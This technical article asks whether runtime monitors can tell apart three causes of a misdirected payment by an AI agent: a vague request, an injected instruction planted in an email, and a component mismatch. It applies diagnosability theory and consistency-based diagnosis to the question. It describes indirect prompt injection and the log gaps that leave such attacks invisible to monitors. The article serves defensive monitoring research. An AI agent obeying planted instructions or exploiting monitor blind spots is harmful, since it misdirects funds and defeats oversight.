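# Can runtime monitors tell which underlying cause produced an AI agent's failure?

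## What does a monitor see when an AI agent fails, and what is a cause?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and the model works through the task in steps. To pay an invoice, for example, it might search the mailbox, read a message, look up the supplier and send the money. Each request from the model to other software is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values the model supplies, such as an amount and an account number. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an agent as a model that selects which tools to invoke, with what arguments and in what order.

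When an agent goes wrong, the main evidence is its trace, the recorded sequence of its steps with whatever inputs, outputs and links someone chose to log. The traces Kekatos and colleagues used contain the messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, include the reasoning, so each step has four parts: what the model thought, what it proposed, what it did and what came back. An agent that repairs a software project often takes more than 40 such steps, which is a lot for a person to read.

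*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a runtime monitor, for software in general, as a program that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". It may work during the run (online) or on a finished recording (offline). The timing affects how the verdict can be used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent tracing, distinguishes checks that can stop a tool call before it goes out, monitors that follow information and state during the run, and inspection afterwards for debugging and recovery. Leucker and Schallhart also require a third verdict besides true and false, "inconclusive", for runs that could still turn out either way. Similarly, a monitor that diagnoses failures needs to abstain when the evidence does not single out one cause.

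*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a very simple monitor that calls no language model, reads only what the agent already produces, and takes a median of 7 microseconds per trace. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of tasks and cut the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%. It catches only errors in the execution of tool calls. If the agent invents a result without calling any tool, the monitor has no observation to check. When the surrounding software gave the model a description of each tool's parameters, malformed calls largely disappeared, and the monitor did worse than abstaining at random.

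### Failure, symptom, fault

A failure is an outcome that falls short of what was wanted of the agent. A fault is the defect or event that led to it. Symptoms, the visible deviations that the fault causes, lie between the two.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that distinguishes failure, symptom and fault. A patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment and to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. The failure is that the patient has no appointment. The symptom is a cancellation that comes before any confirmation. Every tool call returns a success code, so an ordinary log check would pass the run. The order of the calls is not enough to identify the fault, because the model may have overlooked the instruction to keep the old appointment, or some part of the system may have dropped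 that instruction before the model received it.

Engineers define "failure" and "fault" differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption of a system's ability to do its job. That definition fits a broken pump better than a single misdirected payment. Leucker and Schallhart nearly swap the two terms, describing a fault as the sign of a failure. The usage here is closer to that of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. Two of their choices matter for agents.

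"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" measures failure against what the system is for, rather than against its written specification. A system can do exactly what its specification asks and still fail its user, in which case the fault is in the specification. If failure were measured against the specification, an agent that followed an incomplete request to the letter could never fail. The paper also defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, meaning an incorrect state inside the system. Identifying a fault therefore takes judgment, and investigators do not always agree on a true cause. For instance, an attack from outside succeeds only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in, so an investigator could name either the attack or the weakness as the fault.

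### One payment, three causes

Suppose a company's agent has two components. A planner reads the request and any relevant mail and decides which account to pay. A payment component takes that decision and instructs the bank. One supplier, Halden, has two accounts, the first ending in 19 and the second in 72. The company wants its March invoice paid to 19. The money goes to 72. Here are three ways that could happen:

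- **U, an unclear request.** The request was "Pay Halden's March invoice", with no account. The planner had two to choose from and picked 72.
- **I, an injected instruction.** The request named account 19. An email that the agent retrieved contained a line telling it to pay 72 instead. A former bookkeeper of Halden's, who still has access to that account, had planted it.
- **C, a composition error.** The request named 19, the email was an ordinary invoice, and the planner correctly chose 19. It passed this on as "account 1", counting from one. The payment component counts from zero, and for it account 1 is the second account, 72.

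In U and I the two components number accounts the same way. A log that holds only the agent's actions and their status is the same in all three cases:

```
search_email            ok
read_email              ok
get_supplier_accounts   ok
send_payment            ok
```

A monitor that receives only these four lines gets the same input in all three runs, so the runs are observationally equivalent for that monitor. A more capable monitor with the same log couldn't tell them apart either.

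Kekatos and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem, in which an agent reads an inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money in both a legitimate run and an attacked run. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number came from the transaction lookup, while in the attacked run it goes to a number that appears only in the text of an email. A monitor cannot tell the runs apart from the final call alone, but it can from the earlier results, since no lookup returned the attacker's number. That check does not work in the Halden case, because 72 is a genuine account of a genuine supplier and the lookup returns it every time.

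Each of the three causes belongs to a wider class. *Underspecification* is a request or rule that leaves open a detail on which success depends. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort such gaps by what is unclear (the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent may do) and by whether the detail is ambiguous or missing. The Halden request lacks context because it doesn't specify which account. The researchers ran five models in four software frameworks on 48 tasks, first with full instructions and then with each kind of gap, for a total of 20,160 runs. Gaps in the goal tended to leave work visibly unfinished. With gaps in the constraints, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. A run with this class of fault can therefore look finished and successful.

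*Injected input* is text from an untrusted source that the agent treats as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, it is a malicious external fault, and the weakness that lets it in is the agent's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads.

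A *composition error* is a fault in how components are joined, even though each component meets its own description. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a refund system decides that a customer is eligible and outputs fields named "reason" and "amount", but the next component expects "refund_reason_code" and "refund_amount". The refund service rejects the call, and the log contains both a warning about the mismatch and an error. In the Halden handoff, by contrast, nothing rejects the value "1", because it is a valid account index on both sides.

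### Why the kind of fault matters for repair

A monitor can have three jobs. Detection means deciding that some fault has occurred. Isolation means deciding whether the fault is U, I or C. Localization means naming the component or step where the fault entered. The IFAC glossary includes both kind and location under "isolation", but research on agents tends to separate them. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool that diagnoses failed runs and gives the root-cause step and the failure category as separate outputs. The distinction is useful because a monitor can get one right without the other. In both U and I, the wrong account first appears in the planner's decision, so a monitor that identifies that step has not yet determined which of the two caused the failure.

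The causes call for different repairs. After U, the agent should ask which account to use, or the request form should require one. After I, someone should remove the email, find out which other runs read it, and stop the planner from taking payment instructions from incoming mail. After C, a programmer has to make the two components count the same way. None of these repairs fixes the other causes. A better mail filter would not clarify the next vague request, and if the agent asked the user which account to use, the user would answer "19", which the payment component would still turn into 72. Leucker and Schallhart make the same point with a client program that breaks a communication protocol. It may do so for several reasons, such as using an old version of the protocol. In that case the server can switch to the old version and carry on, but the operator cannot identify the reason from the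 violation alone.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues might seem to count against this. They planted errors in small workflows, such as picking the wrong order record or skipping a policy check, and added safeguards one at a time over 96 runs, 72 of them faulty. With no safeguard, 25% of runs ended correctly without an unsafe action along the way. Repair after the end of the run raised that to 50%. Most of the improvement came from interrupting the run as soon as a detector found an anomaly, which raised the rate to 85.4% without anyone having to identify a cause. Telling the repair routine which step was to blame raised it only to 87.5%, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

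But the planted errors were single bad decisions, and an agent can get such a decision right on the second try. The Halden causes would still be there if the agent started again. The request would still be vague, though the planner might guess right by luck, the email would still be in the mailbox, and the components would still count differently. The experiment with planted errors also shows why a late answer is less useful than an early one. Repair after the run fixed the final result in 99% of cases, yet half the runs remained unsafe because some actions could not be undone, as is often true of payments.

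### Where the three causes sit among published failure categories

The best-known list of agent failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), does not separate these causes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) drew the list from seven systems of cooperating agents on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups: problems of specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification or termination.

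MAST includes failures similar to U and C. One mode, with a share of 6.8%, is failure to ask for clarification, although this describes the agent's omission rather than the gap in the request. One of the examples, a handoff that went wrong over the format of a username, closely resembles C. None of the fourteen modes is a planted instruction. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, tried to map attacks onto MAST, but the mapping is not one-to-one. Indirect prompt injection falls under at least five modes, including ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, and the single mode "task derailment" can come from direct injection, indirect injection, poisoned memory or hallucination (the model making something up).

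So most MAST modes are closer to symptoms than to faults in the sense used above. This suits the taxonomy's purpose, which is to describe how agents misbehave, and Cemri and colleagues warn that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes. The ten modes that Bi and colleagues use are somewhat closer to faults. "Insufficient context", "wrong context" and "invocation issue" would roughly fit U, I and C. But "wrong context" includes both an out-of-date record and an attacker's email, and only the email is a security problem.

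### Five things the log could hold

If the names of the actions are not enough, the trace must include something else. Five additions are natural for the payment agent, and the table shows what each would contain in the three runs.

| Logged field | U: unclear request | I: injected instruction | C: composition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Check of the request for missing details | account missing | nothing missing | nothing missing |
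| Retrieved text, with its source | ordinary invoice from Halden | invoice with a line redirecting payment, from an outside sender | ordinary invoice from Halden |
| Planner's choice | 72 | 72 | 19 |
| Handoff, as sent and as received | sent 72, received 72 | sent 72, received 72 | sent 19, received 72 |

Most people would add the payee field first, and it does help with detection. In I and C, a monitor can compare the payee with the account in the request, but the request in U contains no account, so the monitor can detect the failure only after somebody complains.

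The check of the request is a different kind of entry because it is a judgment by another program or model, which can be mistaken. People often leave out details without harm, so a gap in the request does not prove that the gap caused the failure. The retrieved text is useful mainly because the entry also records its source. A recorded link from a value or decision to its origin is called its *provenance*. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes a system, Agent-Sentry, that uses these links to check whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive values in a tool call.

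The log of the handoff has to store which account each component took the "1" to mean. If it stores only the characters that passed between the components, the two entries will match even if they took it to mean different accounts.

The table also simplifies real runs by assuming one fault per run and checks that never err. A vague request can make it easier for a planted line to steer the agent, and then U and I are both true of the same run. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes interact in this way. Even under the table's assumptions, we need to know whether a given set of observations is enough to identify every fault on a list with certainty and within a bounded delay. Engineers call this property diagnosability, and they had to answer the same question for power plants and aircraft long before there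 were AI agents.

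## When do two causes leave the same record?

*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory of diagnosability to the early 1990s, when an engineer from Johnson Controls, a maker of heating and ventilation equipment, spent a year at the University of Michigan. Valves and pumps in such equipment fail in places that technicians cannot easily reach, and there are few sensors, so someone has to work out from a handful of readings which part broke, much as a person reading an agent's log has to work out what caused a failure.

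### Runs, records and kinds of fault

The Michigan group described a system by its states and the events that move it between them. For example, the command "open valve" takes a valve from closed to open. This kind of description, called a discrete-event model, leaves out everything that happens between events. A possible run is any sequence of events that the model permits from its starting state, and L is the set of all possible runs, finished or not.

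The model has to include faulty behaviour. In *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (1996), Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues modelled a pump, a valve and a controller separately, with extra events for the valve sticking open and sticking closed. They then combined the three models into one, so that an event shared by two parts happens in both at once, and added readings from a pressure sensor and a flow sensor.

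An event is *observable* if it reaches the record. In the heating example, the observable events are commands with the readings that follow them, and later changes in the readings. The *unobservable* events are the faults and any other change that no sensor detects. For an agent, a logged tool call with its status is like a command with its reading. The misreading of "account 1" in the Halden case is unobservable in an action-only log, which holds only the calls and their status.

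The *projection*, P, turns a run into its record by erasing the unobservable events and keeping the rest in order. Two runs ω and ω′ are observationally equivalent when P(ω) = P(ω′).

Here is the payment agent in this form, with short names for its four tool calls and with the unobservable events in parentheses:

```
healthy       search       read  lookup       pay
U        (u)  search       read  lookup       pay
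I             search  (i)  read  lookup       pay
C             search       read  lookup  (c)  pay
```

Event (u) is a request arriving without an account number, (i) is the planted email appearing among the search results, and (c) is the misreading of the account index. The four lines are identical except for the parts in parentheses.

The model also sorts fault events into kinds. It makes sense to put several events in one kind when they need the same repair. In the payment example, U, I and C are three kinds with one event each.

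### What the definition requires

Sampath and colleagues published the definition of diagnosability in 1995, in a companion paper called *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*. Lightly adapted, it calls a set of runs L diagnosable if

$$(\forall i)\,(\exists n_i \in \mathbb{N})\,(\forall s \text{ ending in a fault of kind } i)\,(\forall t \text{ that can follow } s)\;\big[\,|t| \ge n_i \Rightarrow D\,\big]$$

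where |t| is the number of events in t, and D is the condition

$$\omega \in L \text{ and } P(\omega) = P(st) \;\Rightarrow\; \omega \text{ contains a fault of kind } i.$$

Whenever a fault of a listed kind occurs, the record proves within a bounded number of further events that a fault of that kind has occurred.

"For every i" means that a single kind of fault that stays hidden makes the whole system undiagnosable. "There is an n_i" sets the delay, and because n_i comes before the runs in the formula, the same number must work for all of them. The run s ends with the fault and t is whatever happens next, so "for every s" and "for every t" mean that the fault must show up in every continuation, not just most. Condition D requires every possible run ω with the same record as s followed by t to contain a fault of kind i, because even one unlikely exception would leave the monitor unable to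 determine whether such a fault occurred.

The delay is measured in events, regardless of what those events do. If the second event after a fault is a bank transfer, a monitor with a delay of two diagnoses the fault only when the transfer happens.

*A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) defines when diagnosability fails. For every delay, there must be a faulty run that continues at least that long after its fault and has the same record as some run without the fault. In a model with finitely many states, a long enough match can be extended forever. If the model has N states, the two runs can be in at most N² different pairs of states. If the faulty run continues for more than N² events after the fault, some pair must occur twice, and both runs can repeat what happened between those two moments indefinitely while their records still match. So a kind of fault is undiagnosable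 exactly when a run with that fault can match the record of a run without it forever, rather than only for a while.

The result covers every conceivable monitor. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, proves that a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when some function from records to verdicts catches every fault within D steps and never raises a false alarm. If the system fails the definition, then no such function exists, and a large language model reading the log is no exception. Bollig also proves a less obvious equivalence. A monitor can identify every fault within D steps if and only if it can also clear healthy runs with the same delay, which means that at any later point in a healthy run it knows that no fault had occurred up to D steps earlier. In a diagnosable system, then, a clean record is evidence too. (With several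 monitors that each receive part of the record, the equivalence breaks down.)

### Detection without isolation

Suppose Halden's accountant complains whenever a payment lands in account 72, and the log records the complaint as the next event. The records of U, I and C now end with a complaint, and the healthy record does not. A monitor can detect that something went wrong, but it still cannot isolate the cause because the three faulty records match.

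Condition D for kind I requires a fault of kind I in *every* matching run, so a matching run with fault C instead breaks the condition just as a healthy run would. But if we merge U, I and C into one kind, "wrong account", then D requires only that every matching run contain one of the three, which is true as soon as the complaint arrives. The merged kind is diagnosable with a delay of five events, which is the longest wait, from the incomplete request to the complaint.

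Merging kinds of fault never makes a diagnosable system undiagnosable, because a monitor that can identify each of two kinds can also identify "one or the other" within the longer of the two delays. But the merged diagnosis is less specific. "Wrong account" is enough for someone who has to recover the money, but it doesn't tell a programmer or a security team whether the problem is theirs. If two kinds of fault have the same repair, such as two wordings of the same planted line, the merged diagnosis is still enough to choose that repair.

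### Never, eventually and within a fixed delay

Bollig uses four tiny systems to separate three degrees of knowledge. In each system, the observer of a healthy run sees the same ordinary signal, p, at every step. An error may occur at any step, and the observer cannot see the error itself. The systems differ in what happens after an error.

| System | What the observer sees once the error occurs | When the observer knows |
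|---|---|---|
| S1 | p at that step and the next, then a different signal, r, forever | within two steps |
| S2 | p forever | never |
| S3 | a blank at that step, then p forever | at once |
| S4 | p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | eventually, with no fixed delay |

S2 describes the payment agent with its four-line log. S4 is like a guarantee that Halden will eventually complain about each wrong payment, but with no waiting period after which it is safe to close the case. S4 fails the definition because n_i must be fixed before the runs.

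S4 is not a counterexample to the argument about N² pairs, even though its finite-state system seems able to delay the signal r for any length of time but not forever. Bollig explains that in an ordinary finite-state model, a system that can wait arbitrarily long can also wait forever, so S4 would turn into S2. Bollig's models are Büchi automata, which have an extra rule about which endless runs count, and here the rule excludes the run that waits forever. Without such a rule, knowing eventually and knowing within a fixed delay are the same.

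Whether S3 can be told apart from S2 depends on whether the record marks steps in which nothing is visible. Bollig's observer counts steps, so such a step leaves a blank. The projection used by Sampath and colleagues removes the blanks, which makes the record of S3 an unbroken row of p's, just like that of S2. A log with consecutive step numbers would preserve the gaps, because the numbers of the unseen steps would be missing from the monitor's copy.

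Timestamps can help in a similar way. Cassez gives an example with two visible events, a and b, that occur more than three time units apart only after a fault. The events come in the same order with or without the fault, but an observer with a clock can tell the runs apart. When Cassez changes one number in the model so that both faulty and fault-free runs can have a gap of, for example, 2.7 units, a clock is no longer enough to distinguish them.

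### Runs that end

The 1995 definition assumes that the system can always do something next. This suits a boiler, and Sampath and colleagues say their approach is meant for failures that need not halt the system. But agents finish their tasks and stop, and the definition, taken literally, gives absurd results for them. In the payment example, only four events follow (u). If we choose n = 5, no continuation is that long, so the definition's condition is met automatically and U counts as diagnosable, even though the monitor never gets any information that would identify it.

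A common repair is to let a finished system idle by adding an unobservable event that loops at every end state. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this can change whether the system is diagnosable, although Cassez considers it harmless because an outside observer sees no difference. Zhang's example is a small automaton with one state where the run stops and another where it can loop forever without producing an observable event. The automaton is diagnosable, but adding the idle loop at the stopping state makes it undiagnosable.

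Zhang is right that the loop changes the answer, but for agents the new answer seems to be the one we want. Once the payment runs can idle, a faulty run can go on indefinitely with the same record as a healthy one, so U is correctly classed as undiagnosable under the definition. Zhang also points to a different repair in a 2006 paper by Qiu and Kumar, who add "or *st* deadlocks" to the condition on length. The fault must then be identifiable from the record after n events or by the end of the run, whichever comes first.

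For the payment agent, the simplest choice is to end every run with an observable event, `end`, that repeats forever. A monitor that works on a finished recording can already detect where it ends, so this event gives the monitor no extra information. It also keeps the model *deadlock-free* (no run gets stuck) and *divergence-free* (no run can go on forever without an observable event), the two conditions under which the standard tests are reliable. *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (2020) calls these the "two fundamental assumptions" on which most methods in the field rely.

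### Faults that nothing has triggered

Some faults stay hidden because nothing uses the broken part. In the pump and valve model, when the pump is off and the valve is closed, the sensors show no pressure and no flow whether the valve is healthy or stuck. The readings differ only after the controller starts the pump and commands the valve to open. A healthy valve then lets water flow, while a stuck one leaves pressure without flow.

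An agent's tools raise the same problem. Suppose a refund tool is set to the wrong currency. If the agent never calls the tool, the record is the same as with the right currency. The definition covers every continuation, including those without a refund, so the fault is undiagnosable however informative the tool's output is. Nearly every misconfigured tool would count as undiagnosable for this reason, so the result would be of little use.

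Sampath and colleagues therefore use a weaker property, I-diagnosability. For each kind of fault, the modeller names one or more observable *indicator* events. The monitor has to identify the fault only if an indicator follows it, and then within a bounded number of events after the indicator. For the refund tool, a natural indicator is a call to it. The wrong setting is I-diagnosable if each call returns the amount and the currency, but not if each call returns only "ok", because a faulty call and a sound one then look the same.

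I-diagnosability gives correspondingly less assurance. It guarantees a diagnosis only once the agent uses the tool, and a wrong setting can go unused for months. The Halden case is similar if we treat the mismatch itself as the fault, rather than the misreading it leads to, because two components that count accounts differently do no harm in a run that only looks up a balance.

### The diagnoser

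To find out whether a system is diagnosable, Sampath and colleagues build a second automaton from the model, called the diagnoser. They first label each state with the kinds of fault that have occurred on the way there, then remove the unobservable events. After each observable event, the diagnoser holds the set of all labelled states the system could be in, given the record so far. If every state in the set has the label for kind I, a fault of kind I has certainly occurred. If only some do, the diagnoser is uncertain about I.

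For the payment agent with the action-only log, the diagnoser is very small:

| Record so far | Faults that may have occurred |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | none, or U |
| search | none, U or I |
| search, read | none, U or I |
| search, read, lookup | none, U, I or C |
| search, read, lookup, pay | none, U, I or C |
| the same, then end, end, … | none, U, I or C |

Each further `end` leads back to the same set, so the diagnoser never resolves the uncertainty. This loop is an *indeterminate cycle*, a loop of uncertain sets that corresponds to both a loop of faulty states and a loop of fault-free states in the original model. Lafortune and colleagues explain that diagnosability fails if the diagnoser contains such a cycle.

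The second half of that condition matters because a diagnoser can stay uncertain forever even when the system is diagnosable. In Bollig's S1, after any long sequence of p's, an error may have occurred at the latest step or the one before, so the diagnoser is uncertain at every step of a healthy run. Yet no particular error stays hidden for more than two steps. The faulty members of the diagnoser's set keep changing, and no single faulty run can stay in the loop. Testing for indeterminate cycles therefore requires going back from the diagnoser to the model to check whether a single faulty run can stay in the loop.

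Once built, the diagnoser can also serve as the monitor, reading the record as it arrives and returning the possible faults. It can be very large, though. For a single kind of fault, a model with 20 states has 40 labelled states, which form 2⁴⁰ possible sets, a little over a trillion. Few models come anywhere near this worst case, and the payment diagnoser has five sets. A monitor can also avoid most of the computation by working out only the sets that come up in the current run. But someone who wants to know in advance whether the log is good enough may have to build the full diagnoser.

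### Two copies side by side

In the early 2000s two groups independently found a way around the diagnoser. One result is in Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, and the other is in a 2002 paper by Yoo and Lafortune. In hindsight, as Lafortune and colleagues remark, it is not surprising that a faster test exists. To prove that a system is *not* diagnosable, we need to produce only two runs, one with the fault and one without, that keep the same record. Two copies of the model are enough to search for them. The method goes by the names "twin plant" and "verifier", and for each kind of fault i it works as follows:

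1. Make a left copy of the model, which may do anything the model permits. It acquires a mark when a fault of kind i occurs, and keeps it.
2. Make a right copy and delete from it every fault of kind i. Faults of other kinds stay in.
3. Require both copies to take observable events together. Each may take an unobservable event alone while the other waits.
4. From the pair of starting states, explore every pair that the two copies can get to.
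5. Look for a loop among pairs in which the left copy has the mark. If there is one, kind i is undiagnosable, and the path to the loop spells out two runs that no monitor can tell apart.

Step 2 makes this a test of isolation because it deletes only some of the faults from the right copy. If we deleted them all, the test would compare faulty runs only with healthy ones, so it would show whether a monitor can detect a fault but not whether it can tell one kind from another.

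For the model with 20 states, the left copy has at most 40 labelled states and the right copy has 20, so there are at most 800 pairs to explore, compared with a trillion sets. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Cassez notes that if there are several kinds of fault, we run the test once for each. Cassez also describes a version for a fixed delay, in which the left copy counts its events since the fault. The search then only has to check whether the count can reach the limit while the records still match, instead of looking for loops.

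The test in this form is reliable only for models that are deadlock-free and divergence-free. In Zhang's example, it reports a diagnosable automaton as undiagnosable. Such an error can occur when the marked left copy has stopped permanently while the right copy repeats a cycle of unobservable events. The pairs then form a loop even though the faulty run has stopped.

Later work used general-purpose software for the search. *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti et al., 2003) duplicates the model in the same way and uses a model checker, a program that determines whether a model satisfies a logical formula. *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms* (Rintanen and Grastien) encodes the search for a matching pair as one large formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for values that make the formula true.

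### The test on the payment agent

Take kind I, the planted email, with the action-only log. The left copy may contain (i) and the right copy may not.

| Log entry | Left copy | Right copy |
|---|---|---|
| search | search | search |
| none | (i), and the mark appears | waits |
| read | read | read |
| lookup | lookup | lookup |
| pay | pay | pay |
| end, end, … | end, end, … | end, end, … |

The last row is a loop and the left copy has the mark, so I is undiagnosable. The right copy in the table is a healthy run, but it could also have taken (u) at the start or (c) before the payment without changing the log. The tests for U and C give the same result, again with a healthy run on the right. Merging the three kinds would therefore not help here, because with this log a monitor cannot even detect that something went wrong.

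Suppose the software that fetches mail also writes an entry, `outside_line`, after any email from an outside sender that contains a payment instruction. In the run with the planted email, the record becomes search, read, outside_line, lookup, pay. The two copies move together through `read` as before, with the mark on the left. The left copy can then only take `outside_line`, which the right copy cannot take. The right copy could go on to `lookup`, whether or not it has another fault from taking (u) or (c), but the left copy cannot join it. The pair cannot move any further together, so there is no loop with a mark, and I is diagnosable. The delay is two events, `read` and `outside_line`, which leaves time to stop the payment.

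The same entry does not help distinguish U from C. Neither involves a planted email, so their records are unchanged and still match a healthy run's all the way into the `end` loop. Separating the two requires other entries, and finding the set that separates all the causes with the least overhead is a different problem.

The finding that I is diagnosable depends on how the model defines (i), which so far has meant that the planted email *arrived*. A full injected instruction is one that the agent also follows, and planners sometimes ignore planted text. If we redefine (i) as the moment when the planner adopts the instruction, and add runs in which the planner reads the line but ignores it, the left copy can read the email, log `outside_line` and obey, while the right copy reads it, logs `outside_line` and carries on correctly. Their records match forever, so I is undiagnosable again. Even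 a complaint from Halden would not prove that the planner adopted the instruction, because the planner might have ignored the email and chosen account 19, and the payment component might then have misread the index.

The entry therefore shows that the agent was exposed to the planted line, but not that the line had any effect. The paired-copy test is good at revealing such gaps, provided the model includes the runs that expose them. If the modeller leaves out the planner that ignores the email, the test will find no gap. An exact model is much harder to build for an agent that behaves partly at random than for a valve, which can stick in only a limited number of ways.

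### Opacity, the opposite property

Security researchers often want the reverse of diagnosability. An event is *opaque* to an observer if the observer can never be certain that it has occurred, because at every moment of every run that contains the event, some run without it has the same record. Lafortune and colleagues credit the idea to Mazaré's 2004 work on cryptographic protocols and paraphrase it as "plausible deniability".

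Opacity is a stronger condition than a lack of diagnosability. A fault is not diagnosable if at least one run with the fault keeps matching a run without it, and it is opaque if every run with the fault does. With the action-only log, U, I and C are each opaque, since any run with one of these faults looks exactly like a healthy run. If the log includes `outside_line` and (i) again means arrival, I is diagnosable. Many real checks would fall between these two cases. If the mail software recognizes some planted lines but misses others that an attacker has reworded, I is neither diagnosable nor opaque. The monitor identifies I with certainty in the flagged cases and must abstain in the rest. This kind of model contains no probabilities, so it cannot be used to calculate how often the monitor would have to abstain.

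The two properties can conflict in the same log. A company may remove the text of emails from its traces to keep its customers' business opaque to its own staff, but this may well make a line planted in an email opaque to its monitor too.

Opacity is also harder to check than diagnosability. Bollig proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Lafortune and colleagues attribute the difference to what counts as a counterexample. Two runs with the same record refute diagnosability, but refuting opacity takes a run with the secret event and proof that *no* innocent run has the same record. A second copy of the model can supply one innocent run at a time, but ruling out all of them requires tracking every state that an innocent run could have reached, which brings back the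 diagnoser's exponentially many sets.

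## How can a monitor find the faulty part from a description of correct behaviour?

The models in the previous section have to contain the faults, but nobody can list every way a language model might go wrong. A second approach to diagnosis, which needs no such list, looks for contradictions between what happened and a description of how each component behaves when it works. The two main papers on this approach are Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), which supplied the logic, and de Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), which presented a program that diagnoses digital circuits.

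### Conflicts

Reiter's theory takes as input a system description, a list of components and a set of observations. Each rule in the description has the form "if this component is normal, it does the following".

To use the method on the payment agent, let us split the agent into four components. A reader R extracts the amount from the invoice. A planner S copies that amount into the payment order and chooses the account. A handoff H turns the planner's choice into an account number in the order. A payer T sends the order to the bank. The rules are:

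```
R normal:  amount read       = amount on the invoice
S normal:  amount in order   = amount read
           account chosen    = account in the request
H normal:  account in order  = account chosen
T normal:  bank transfer     = order
```

Suppose the log holds the invoice, the request, the order and the bank transfer. The invoice is for £4,800 and the request names account 19, but the order is for £8,400 to account 72. The transfer matches the order.

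If R and S were both normal, the order would be for £4,800. It isn't, so at least one of them is faulty. {R, S} is a *conflict*, a set of components that cannot all be normal given the observations. By the same reasoning, the wrong payee gives a second conflict, {S, H}. T is in neither conflict because the log shows the order that T received, and T carried it out correctly. If the log held only the bank transfer, both predictions would also depend on T, and the conflicts would be {R, S, T} and {S, H, T}.

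These rules describe correct behaviour, not specific faults such as misread digits, planted emails or accounts counted from zero. If a component is abnormal, its rule no longer applies, and the component may do anything. The method therefore needs no list of faults and can implicate a component that failed in a way nobody foresaw. However, it can point only to the component, not to the kind of fault.

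Clearing a component is also harder. De Kleer and Williams point out that when a prediction and a measurement agree, the components involved may still be faulty, since two errors can cancel out or the fault may not matter for these inputs. They contrast this with SOPHIE, an earlier system that had a complete list of the ways each component could fail and could clear a component by ruling out all of them. In the payment example, the correct transfer gives us no reason to suspect T, but it doesn't prove that T is sound.

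### From conflicts to diagnoses

A diagnosis, for Reiter, is a smallest set of components whose abnormality would remove every contradiction. Write SD for the system description, OBS for the observations, COMPS for the components and AB(c) for "c is abnormal". Then Δ is a diagnosis if it is a minimal set such that

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{AB(c) \mid c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg AB(c) \mid c \in COMPS \setminus \Delta\}$$

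is consistent. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside Δ would do.

Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal *hitting sets* of the conflicts, where a hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. Every conflict contains a faulty component, so a diagnosis that included none of a conflict's members would leave that conflict's contradiction unresolved. Conversely, if a set hits every conflict, no conflict lies entirely outside it, so we can assume that all the components outside it are normal.

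The conflicts {R, S} and {S, H} have two minimal hitting sets. One is {S}, because S is in both conflicts. This would mean the planner got both the amount and the account wrong. The other is {R, H}, which would mean the reader misread the amount and the handoff independently changed the account. The set {R, S} also hits both conflicts, but it is not minimal, since S alone is enough.

A program can find these sets without computing every conflict first. Reiter's algorithm uses a theorem prover to find any one conflict, here {R, S}, and branches on its members. On the branch where S is faulty, the prover finds no contradiction among the remaining components, so {S} is a diagnosis. On the branch where R is faulty, the prover finds the conflict {S, H}. Adding S would give a superset of {S}, so the algorithm drops that branch, and adding H gives the second diagnosis, {R, H}. The search takes four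 calls to the prover. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, later showed that the published algorithm can miss diagnoses, and corrected it.

In the worst case, a monitor for a system with n components would have to consider 2ⁿ sets of components as possible diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams report that one, two or three faulty components can usually explain the symptoms, which keeps the work manageable. If each of 40 steps in an agent's run counted as a component, there would be 10,700 sets of one to three steps.

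A harder problem is that one language model often makes most of an agent's decisions. Reiter shows that a single component is a diagnosis exactly when it is in every conflict. If the same model reads the invoice, chooses the account and fills in the order, and we treat it as one component, "the model is faulty" will explain nearly every failure. That may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. A useful diagnosis needs smaller components, and the log has to record what passed between them.

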